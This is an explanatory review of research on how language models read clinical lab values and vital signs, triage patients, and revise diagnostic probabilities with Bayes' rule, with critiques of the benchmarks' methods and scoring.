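In 2024, open models often failed to recognise abnormal laboratory results. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) gave three models based on Llama 2 the laboratory results of 2,400 real patients with acute abdominal pain. Each result came with its reference range, and the models had to say whether it was below, within or above that range. Llama 2 Chat recognised 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones, WizardLM 45.8% and 24.1%, and OASST 70.2%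 and 77.2%. Random guessing would score about 33%. The rules on using these records kept GPT-4 out of the test, so the results don't cover the best models of the time.

In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same two links. Their benchmark, ClinicNumRobBench, uses vital signs from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified hospital records. Each patient has 1 to 50 sets of readings. The same readings appear in three formats: a list of labelled fields, a fixed sentence, and text modelled on real clinical notes, which often abbreviate the names of vital signs and leave out units.

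A program filled in 42 question templates and computed the answers. Retrieval questions ask for one reading at a stated time. Comparison questions ask when a reading first crossed a threshold, or when it was highest or lowest. Aggregation questions ask how many times an event, such as a fast heart rate, happened. Arithmetic questions ask for a calculation, such as an average blood pressure.

Nguyen and colleagues state that the benchmark has 1,624 questions, but their counts for the four tasks (240, 600, 383 and 201) add up to 1,424. The total is probably wrong, because the scores fit the task counts. For example, one model's arithmetic score of 73.17% is 439 out of 600. If the 200 missing questions belonged to that task, it would have 800 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 800 gives 73.17%.

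The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, first with labelled fields and then with note-style text.

| Model | Retrieval | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 → 99 | 87 → 72 | 79 → 62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 → 96 | 95 → 83 | 83 → 72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 96 | 94 → 79 | 74 → 62 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 → 95 | 79 → 68 | 60 → 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 100 → 88 | 94 → 77 | 77 → 63 |
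| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 90 | 71 → 60 | 77 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 97 → 85 | 64 → 43 | 43 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100 → 90 | 67 → 53 | 60 → 49 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 → 92 | 63 → 40 | 42 → 31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, reasoning on | 98 → 89 | 53 → 47 | 55 → 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 → 89 | 18 → 26 | 16 → 21 |
| Huatuo-o1-8B (medical) | 97 → 83 | 50 → 28 | 35 → 26 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 98 → 90 | 36 → 34 | 50 → 44 |
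| MediPhi-4B (medical) | 95 → 87 | 30 → 21 | 16 → 14 |
| UltraMedical-8B (medical) | 90 → 66 | 27 → 19 | 31 → 15 |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 98 → 91 | 2 → 2 | 16 → 15 |
| Meditron3-Llama-8B (medical) | 76 → 74 | 2 → 3 | 15 → 12 |

Most models can find a number, usually scoring above 85% on retrieval. Scores on comparison and aggregation vary much more, and a few models score below 15%. The lowest comparison scores may partly reflect the marking, which requires the exact date and time. MedGemma scored 2% on questions where Gemma-3-4B, the model it was built from, scored 63%. Medical training seems unlikely to have removed nearly all of the model's ability to compare numbers, and a change in how it writes its answers could lower the score as much.

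The best models may be better at comparing readings than their scores suggest. With labelled fields, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 with reasoning found the first reading to cross a threshold 97% to 100% of the time, but both scored 89.58% on finding the highest reading and 92.71% on the lowest. Unrelated models with identical scores probably missed many of the same questions, likely because two readings sometimes tie for highest and the answer key accepts only one of the times.

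Note-style text lowered nearly every score. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to abbreviations and missing units, which fits the results for the smaller models. Making only those two changes to the fixed sentence lowered Gemma-3-4B's aggregation score from 44% to 31%. The same changes lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score only from 82% to 79%, while the full note-style text lowered it to 72%, so most of its loss must have another cause. The notes are nearly three times as long as the fixed sentences, and a manual check of 100 samples found errors in 4 of them.

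The chance of a reading error also grows with the length of the record. GPT-5 misread 1.25% of single values in the notes. At that rate, the chance of misreading at least one value in a series of ten is about 12% (1 − 0.9875^10), though not every misreading would change the count.

Medical training did not guarantee skill with numbers. MediPhi got 22% of the arithmetic right, while its base model got 76%, though the base model had the advantage of running with reasoning on. UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1, whose training included written-out reasoning, did better than their base model at comparisons when the fields were labelled. A hospital considering a medically trained model should therefore test it on numbers first.

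### Noticing an abnormal value unprompted

When a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's day, the model has to pick out the abnormal readings itself, whereas a benchmark question specifies which reading to look for. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), using 100 days of data from people with dementia who were being monitored at home. A program marked every reading outside fixed limits, such as a systolic blood pressure above 140 mmHg, and the researchers counted how many of these each summary mentioned.

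| What the model received | Models | Abnormal events mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| The raw readings | Four Llama and Gemma models | 0% to 2% |
| Averages, extremes and abnormality flags | The same four | 19% to 37% |
| Graphs with the limits drawn in | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% |

One summary stated that a patient's blood pressure "remained within normal limits" on a day when the systolic pressure reached 177. Another gave a peak of 150 at about one o'clock, but the true peak was 188 at 14:36. Nothing in the writing indicated such errors. GPT-4o-mini rated Llama-3-8B's summaries 4 out of 5 for clarity whether they mentioned none of the abnormal events or a third of them.

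The gap between the first two rows overstates the benefit of computed statistics. The prompt for raw readings asked for "significant spikes/dips" but gave no limits, while the other prompts listed the limits and told the model to write "Abnormally High" or "Abnormally Low". A reading counted only if the summary explicitly called it abnormal, so a summary that just reported a pressure of 177 would have scored nothing. Gemini is a much stronger model than the other four, so the results don't show that graphs are better than statistics.

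Even so, the best set-up left out more than half of the abnormal events. Shukla and colleagues found all of them with a simple rule. A monitoring service could use the same rule to list the abnormal readings before a model writes anything.

### Weighing the results for a patient

Stronger models make few mistakes in listing abnormal results when the report prints the reference intervals next to the results. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Yang, 2026) tested the three models in August 2025 on 100 real blood counts from patients with blood diseases at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The prompt, in Chinese, included the patient's complaint, the examination findings, the clinician's initial suspicion and any alerts from the analyser. Four laboratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

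The lists of abnormal results contained only one recorded fabrication, from DeepSeek R1, which misread a reference interval. GPT-5 made 12 factual errors in explaining the analyser's alerts, such as recommending that white-cell counts be corrected by hand, which modern analysers do automatically. All three models made errors at the third link, such as inferring the state of a disease from a single result without considering the patient's history. Grok 4 also gave generic management advice in nine cases.

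Yang then removed the clinician's initial suspicion from the prompt and kept everything else.

| Model | Agreed with the initial suspicion | Right diagnosis, suspicion included | Right diagnosis, suspicion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 92% | 77% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 89% | 72% |

The right-hand column is probably the better measure of how well the models interpret a blood count themselves, because it shows their performance without a doctor's opinion about the answer. Yang takes the drop as evidence that models need clinical context to interpret results, but the models still had the complaint and the examination findings.

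The first two columns show how often each model disagreed with the clinician. DeepSeek R1 was right in 92 cases and agreed with the clinician in 80, so it was right while disagreeing in at least 12. Grok 4 disagreed only four times. A model that mostly repeats the clinician's suspicion can score well but be of little use as a second opinion.

All these patients were ill, and Yang chose cases whose blood counts had typical abnormal patterns. About half of the 449 patients first considered had normal or less distinctive counts and were left out. The study therefore can't show whether the models would alarm a healthy person over a slightly low platelet count. (How far one result should move a diagnosis is a question of probability, and needs its own tests.)

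### Advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing its advice on how soon to seek care. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by testing each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

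The prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Half of the vignettes had one right letter, and the other half had two acceptable ones. For the vignettes with one right letter, accuracy was as follows:

| Right advice | Symptoms and history only | With results |
|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 89.1% | 96.9% |
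| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| All | 54.6% | 77.9% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), choosing C each time when the patient needed more urgent care. The widely reported 52% comes from only two medical emergencies. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in diabetes, in 5 of 32. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out the reliance on two emergencies, and added that the 16 experimental conditions changed the answers so little that they hardly counted as separate tests.

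Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. With these included, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 emergency responses (17%). That rate isn't a reliable estimate for emergencies in general either, because it depends on which six conditions the researchers chose. The results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognises an obvious emergency but can miss one that is still developing.

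In one response about the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health found the carbon dioxide result, compared it correctly and interpreted it partly correctly, but still gave the wrong advice. After 12 hours of wheezing and four uses of an inhaler, the patient had a peak flow of 320 litres per minute, against a personal best of 520, and a carbon dioxide pressure of 46 mmHg. The usual upper limit for carbon dioxide is about 45, so 46 is barely abnormal on its own. But a person who is breathing fast should have a low level, and a raised one suggests that the breathing is starting to fail. The response called the result an early sign of poor ventilation, but treated the fact that the patient was still "speaking in full sentences" as reassuring.

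In the ketoacidosis case, all five failures occurred in the version with laboratory results. ChatGPT Health named "early or mild" ketoacidosis but treated the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition, but the patient narrowly missed the diagnostic thresholds in the 2024 consensus report that they cite. The report requires a ketone level of at least 3.0 mmol/L, together with a blood pH below 7.3 or a bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L. This patient's values were 2.8, 7.31 and 18. Waiting up to 48 hours would still be unsafe for someone with type 1 diabetes, nausea and rising ketones.

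### What the added results changed

Adding results raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy by 23 percentage points, mostly by preventing false alarms. It gave a net 56 more correct answers with results than without, including 39 more for patients who could safely stay at home. Without results, it unnecessarily sent 95% of those patients to a doctor.

For emergencies, accuracy was slightly lower with results than without them, but the difference could easily be chance. Under-triage also moved in opposite directions for the two conditions, falling from 15 to 13 of 16 responses for asthma and rising from 0 to 5 of 16 for ketoacidosis. A normal result can lead a model to under-triage a condition that the result doesn't rule out, as the potassium result did here.

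Laboratory results at first seemed to have a more alarming effect in a scenario about a person with suicidal thoughts who had considered taking pills. ChatGPT showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the scenario had no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. After a reviewer asked for more cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the test to seven scenarios.

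The effect didn't hold up across the seven scenarios. In another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses with results and in 7 of the 16 without. Across all seven, it appeared in 18 of 112 responses with results and 23 of 112 without. In their published reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the banner's appearance was not systematically related to results. They argue instead that it appeared more often for people who hadn't identified a method of suicide than for people who had. That is also weak evidence, because each side of the comparison rests on a single scenario. The clearer finding is that the banner was missing from 183 of the 224 responses, all of which concerned someone with suicidal thoughts.

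### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Few patients ask for a single-letter answer, and the prompt told ChatGPT Health to give one even if it would normally ask a question first. When a reviewer suggested allowing open-ended answers, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed choices made the scoring reproducible, and added the format to their limitations. They had tried only one prompt template, with and without results. They also argued that real patients would probably get worse advice because their messages are less complete. OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model.

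Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection on other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. They began with an asthma case of their own and changed only the answer format. When the models had to choose a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right in every run in both formats.

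This result reversed on the original vignettes, so it supports the objection less strongly than it seems to. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models all 60 vignettes, both as first written and as messages giving the same facts in a patient's own words. A doctor checked the rewritten messages.

| Patient's message | Answer | Acceptable advice, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
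|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the form of the answer. Under-triage was less common when models answered with a letter. The scoring partly explains this. Two model judges converted each free-text answer into a letter, and every "under-triaged" emergency answer had advised the patient to see someone the same day. The scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges scored this advice as C. For a worsening asthma attack, "today" may be too late, but it is much better advice than "within two days". Many free-text answers also told the patient to go at once if some further sign was present, which a single letter can't express.

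Rewriting the messages did not make the models' answers worse when they answered with a letter. This is some evidence against the argument that real patients would get worse advice, although real patients leave out facts and the rewritten messages kept them all.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because models differ widely on the identical prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the two emergency vignettes without results on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in all 16 conditions. Their counts of emergency referrals can be set beside those from the original study:

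| Model | Asthma | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

GPT-5.2 got this asthma case right every time when answering with a letter, but it usually failed the retesters' own asthma case in the same format. Claude Opus 4.6 did the reverse. Answering with a letter can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, depending on both the model and the case.

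ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest that having to answer with a letter didn't cause its asthma answers. It was prompted to write its explanation first, and in the published examples it recommends "prompt medical evaluation" or "prompt medical reassessment" but never tells the patient to go to an emergency department. This evidence is only indirect, because the examples are a selection and ChatGPT Health could see the four options when it wrote the explanations. Retesting the product with free-text answers would give better evidence.

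Chatbots can also do well on emergencies when they have to answer with a letter from a fixed scale. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 general chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 112 psychiatric cases and a similar four-letter scale. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), and 97% of their errors across all cases overstated the urgency. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 20% right, whereas ChatGPT Health did best on its middle levels. The cases were also hard for doctors, any two of whom chose the same level only 63% of the time.

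In both studies, the models missed emergencies because they gave too much weight to the absence of a classic warning sign. The psychiatric chatbots often identified that a person was deteriorating badly but chose the less urgent letter because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. ChatGPT Health made a similar error with the asthma patient, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

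### Confidence in the wrong advice

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost as high when it made these errors (76.1% on average) as when it answered correctly (79.3%). Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared responses to the same vignette, to remove the effect of case difficulty, and found that confidence didn't predict which answers were right.

Its average confidence was nevertheless close to its accuracy. About 81% of all 960 responses gave acceptable advice, and the average confidence was about 79%. The published margin of error implies that the confidence figures also cover all 960 responses. A developer who checked only these averages would have seen little sign that 28 of 32 asthma responses under-triaged the patient.

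In the psychiatric study, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that missed an emergency. A clinic that asked a doctor to check only the less confident answers would have caught none of these errors.

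## How far a test result should change a diagnosis

A patient who tests positive for a disease usually wants to know how likely they are to have it. That probability is separate from a model's confidence in its answer. A model can justifiably have 99% confidence in its answer that the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease.

Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic with the same symptoms, 100 of them have a certain infection, and everyone takes the same test.

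| Result | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Doctors use five terms for the figures in such a table:

- The pre-test probability is the chance of disease before the test, here 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, 810 / 900 = 90%.
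- The likelihood ratio of a positive result is how many times more common that result is in people with the disease than in people without it, 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.
- The post-test probability is the chance of disease once the result is known, 90 / 180 = 50% after a positive result.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table. It uses odds, which are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

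post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio.

The pre-test odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9. Multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9 and lowers the probability to 10 / 820, or about 1.2%.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of infection before testing (the pre-test probability), and the test is correct for 90% of infected people and 90% of uninfected people. A positive result raises the chance of infection to 50%. Among 100 such patients, 9 of the 10 who are infected would test positive, and so would 9 of the 90 who are not. Many people would answer 90%, because the test is right 90% of the time, but this confuses the share of infected people who test positive with the chance that someone who tests positive is infected. That chance would be 90% only if the pre-test probability were 50%. At a pre-test probability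 of 1%, it would be about 8%.

A model can be calibrated without making this revision. One that ignored the test and assigned all 1,000 people a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, like the model that always gave 75%. Its Brier score would be 0.09, compared with about 0.055 for a model that assigned 50% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

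Clinicians often get these probabilities wrong themselves. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 100 times on each of five cases that 553 clinicians had answered in a national survey in 2018 and 2019. The table gives the median estimates before a test and after a positive result, with the likelihood ratio implied by each change in brackets. For the correct ranges, the ratios come from pairing the low end before the test with the low end after it, and likewise for the high ends.

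| Case | Correct range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% (2.6) | 72% → 95% (7.4) | 80% → 95% (4.8) |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% (15 to 33) | 1% → 8% (8.6) | 5% → 50% (19) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4% → 2–11% (2 to 3) | 3% → 69% (72) | 10% → 70% (21) |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% → 0–8% | 26% → 90% (26) | 20% → 80% (16) |
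| Hypothetical test, after a positive result | 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4 overreacted most clearly in the ischaemia case. Its starting estimate was in the correct range, but it rose to 69% after a result that justified 11% at most. The clinicians' final estimate was almost the same, though their starting estimate was less accurate. In the breast cancer case, GPT-4's final estimate was correct only because it started too high and then revised too little. Scoring only the final probability would miss both errors. GPT-4's starting estimate in this case may have been 2%, since the published median of 1% lies outside the published interquartile range, and its revision would then be even smaller.

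The hypothetical test was a plain statistics problem. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. GPT-4 got this right almost every time, while the typical clinician answered 95%. So in 2023 GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule to a formal problem, but its estimates for the realistic cases often didn't follow the rule.

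In the urinary case, the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms, which isn't an infection but was labeled as one in the question. Some clinicians noticed the error, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the label, and no likelihood ratio could correct that mistake.

Rodman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after a negative result. Part of this advantage comes from comparing 100 runs of one model with 553 different people, who vary more. In the urinary case, GPT-4's median estimate before testing was further from the truth than the clinicians' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller (26 points against 32) because some clinicians gave very high estimates. The study used five simple cases and a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

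### Where the starting figure comes from

Bayes' rule requires a pre-test probability, which depends on how common a disease is among real patients. The probability a model assigns to the word "Yes" comes from patterns in text and can't serve as the pre-test probability. In the hospital study by Gao and colleagues, the probability of "Yes" stayed near one third for every patient.

An error in the starting probability also makes the final probability wrong. If a doctor starts from 11%, the true share of those patients who had heart failure, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 9 comes back positive, the chance of heart failure rises to about 53%. Starting from the model's estimate of 33%, the doctor would get 82%.

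When Llama3-70B was asked to state the probability of heart failure as a percentage, its expected calibration error was 0.77 when the prompt left out the patient's sex and 0.01 when sex was included. If the published figures are right, adding the patient's sex must have lowered the average estimate from somewhere near 88% to about 11%, far more than that detail could justify. Despite the low error in the second case, stated percentages in this study ranked patients hardly better than chance. The prompts also described every patient as "getting worse", which probably made it harder for the models to judge who was at risk.

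Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the models' internal activations, and for sepsis it did nearly as well as one trained on the original records. The activations evidently still carried useful information about the patients, but the probabilities the models gave didn't reflect it.

### Script concordance tests

The likelihood ratio is rarely known in real cases, so medical schools often assess how students revise a diagnosis by comparing their answers with expert opinion. A script concordance test describes a patient and a hypothesis, such as a blood clot in the lung, then adds a fact, such as a swollen calf. The student rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

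A panel of experts rates the same items. Under the usual scoring rule, the panel's most common rating earns full credit, and every other rating earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. If six experts out of ten choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, the ratings earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points respectively.

McCoy and colleagues turned this method into a benchmark for language models, published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the benchmark has 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. The human comparison group was 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors).

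The final study, PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, tested ten models and reports scores of 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models matched or beat the students on several of the examinations but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

McCoy and colleagues also found that models overused the ends of the scale and often failed to choose 0 when the new fact was irrelevant. The overuse of extreme ratings fits GPT-4's reaction to the ischaemia test, but ratings are weaker evidence than probabilities because the scale doesn't define "much more likely". A positive test that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50% could reasonably be rated +1 or +2, so a model might choose +2 too often simply because it uses "much" more freely than doctors do.

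The low scores don't independently confirm the overreaction either. On the swollen calf item, a model that chose +2 would lose half a point even though it got the direction right. If panels tend to avoid the extremes, that habit produces both the pattern of ratings and the low scores.

PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, beat the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, but another reasoning model, o3, came first.

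### When the experts disagree

An obvious objection to these tests is that the experts disagree, so the scoring key is itself uncertain. On the example item, a randomly chosen member of the panel would score

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77.

A score of 100% is therefore the wrong standard, and o3's 67.8% doesn't mean it was wrong about a third of the time. Disagreement among the experts can also make an item too easy. If ten experts split evenly across the five ratings, every answer earns full credit.

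In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement on real emergency cases. A physician turned the notes of 194 cases into a series of steps, each with a new finding such as a laboratory result or a scan. Two other physicians independently rated how each finding changed the likelihood of the candidate diagnoses, and they gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. A third physician settled the differences to produce the answer key.

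The two physicians agreed much better on the order of the diagnoses at the end of a case, with a rank correlation of 0.766. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.634 with the agreed key. This comparison probably favors the models, because the agreed key should contain fewer individual quirks than one physician's ranking. So the physicians' disagreement explains part of the models' shortfall, but apparently not all of it.

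The objection matters most for the size of a revision. Two doctors who choose +1 and +2 agree that the finding supports the diagnosis, but two who choose +2 and −2 would treat the patient differently. Mehandru and colleagues therefore score revisions with a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which a one-step difference counts a quarter as much as a complete reversal. Seven of the models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Phi-4, a small model, scored 0.54.

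Extra reasoning didn't help here. GPT-5.2 did about equally well with and without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ordered the diagnoses slightly worse with it. Claude also made 737 nonzero revisions with reasoning, compared with 418 without, which looks like the failure to leave a hypothesis unchanged that McCoy and colleagues describe. GPT-5.2 made slightly fewer with reasoning (323, compared with 354 without), so the effect seems to depend on the model.

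The models did much better when the prompt included the physician's explanation of each finding. For example, GPT-5.2 with reasoning put the right diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. Mehandru and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack a structured way to revise a diagnosis more than they lack medical knowledge. However, one of their sample explanations describes a clot in the lung as "the least likely diagnosis", which reveals much of the answer.

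Expert panels are expensive, and some teachers are trying to do without them. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes a 32-item test for 25 medical students in which ChatGPT-4o wrote the items and six language models replaced the expert panel. If models overuse extreme ratings, students would learn to do the same from a key made this way, and a model tested against it would look better than it is.

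### Revising an estimate as results arrive

Researchers can avoid panels altogether by setting problems with a calculable answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven open Llama and Qwen models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next one. If every bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance of heads as

(1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips),

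so eight heads in ten flips give 9/12, or 75%. The models usually moved in the right direction. Small ones stayed too close to the middle, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

Samanta and colleagues' result may not show the same overreaction, because they took the probability of heads from the models' token probabilities. This raises the same problem as the word "Yes" did. The best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model could put nearly all its probability on that answer without believing that the coin almost never lands tails. In a separate triage task with simulated patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms, models also tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs within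 a conversation.

In the most direct medical test, Zeng and Zhang had Qwen3-8B use intensive-care records to estimate the chance that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then changed the latest breathing measurements and kept the rest of the record fixed (*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, 2026).

| Strength of the change | Worsening | Improving |
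|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

Adding neutral information did not change the estimates, so this small model, at least, could ignore plainly irrelevant information. Its stronger reaction to bad news looks like a bias, but Bayes' rule can also produce unequal changes. From a starting probability of 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability by 49 percentage points, while equally strong opposing evidence, with a ratio of 1/9, lowers it by 25.

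Zeng and Zhang allowed for this by dividing each revision by the largest revision possible in that direction. By this measure, a model that followed Bayes' rule from a starting risk of 30% would react more to good news, moving 85% of the way to zero, than to bad news, moving 71% of the way to 100%. Qwen3-8B reacted more to strong bad news at every level of starting risk, including the lowest. The bias is therefore probably real at low risks, as long as the paired changes were equally informative. That condition is hard to confirm, because a fall in oxygen may be more informative to a doctor than an equal rise.

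Zeng and Zhang also kept the patient's current condition fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate given to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. A doctor should consider an earlier estimate if it rests on facts missing from the current record. If the record already contains those facts, using the estimate too counts the same evidence twice.

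In ordinary use, the earlier estimate was the model's own. Including it made the next prediction worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%, and the average error grew in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even without the earlier estimate, Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% for every patient. A hospital that saves a stronger model's risk estimates in the patient's record would still need to check whether an early mistake keeps pulling later estimates towards it.

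## Values that are implausible or impossible

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change the probability of a diagnosis, assuming the result is correct. If someone mistyped the number, even a correctly calculated probability will be based on the wrong value.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, sent OpenAI's o3 a doctor's message about a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and had a breast abscess. The doctor asked how best to drain it and which antibiotic to use. Pan and colleagues had changed her temperature from 39.2°C to 48°C. The highest body temperature anyone is known to have survived is about 46.5°C, so the new reading was impossible. o3 replied with a structured summary of the treatment and didn't mention the temperature.

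### Would a calibrated model have caught it?

The argument that it would has four steps:

1. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right.
2. If a number in the question is wrong, the answer is more likely to be wrong.
3. A calibrated model is therefore less confident when a number is wrong.
4. When a model is less confident, it questions the number.

Step 2 fails for this patient. An abscess that hasn't cleared up with antibiotics needs draining whether her temperature is 38°C or 40°C, so o3's advice on drainage could be right, and high confidence in it could be justified. That confidence is separate from the chance that the temperature is right, which here is zero. The true temperature still matters, because a woman with a fever of 40.5°C may need hospital treatment for sepsis, while one at 37.8°C may not.

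Step 3 doesn't follow from step 1, because calibration is an average over many answers. Suppose one message in 200 contains a wrong number, and a model answers 90% of the other messages correctly but none of the faulty ones. Its accuracy is 0.995 × 0.90 ≈ 89.6%. If it states 90% confidence every time, its expected calibration error is about 0.005, far lower than that of any model in the Boie study, even though it missed every wrong number.

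Someone could defend the argument by also requiring calibration among the faulty messages. The model would then have to assign low confidence to those messages and 90% to the rest, which it can do only if it can already tell them apart. That makes the argument circular, because calibration was supposed to provide this ability.

Step 4 is also doubtful. As with the missing potassium result, low confidence doesn't identify which fact to ask about. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* cites a result by Kalai and Vempala that even calibrated models will produce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

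Calibration could help if it applied to a different question, namely how likely the reading is to be a mistake. That depends on two frequencies:

chance of a mistake = E / (E + T).

T is how often a true reading of that size occurs, and E is how often a mistake produces one. Suppose that 25 of 100,000 recorded temperatures are 42°C or higher, and that 5 of these are true and 20 are mistakes. A reading in that range then has a 20 / 25 = 80% chance of being a mistake. At 48°C, T is zero, so the reading is certainly a mistake, however careful the nurse was. At 39.2°C, T is in the thousands, and the reading is very unlikely to be a mistake. By the definition used so far, a value is implausible if its chance of being a mistake is above 50%.

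E depends on whether the number came from a laboratory's computer, a parent or a dictated note. It is practically zero in exam questions, because examiners check their numbers. If a model learned medicine largely from such questions, its training would have done little to teach it that a number might be wrong.

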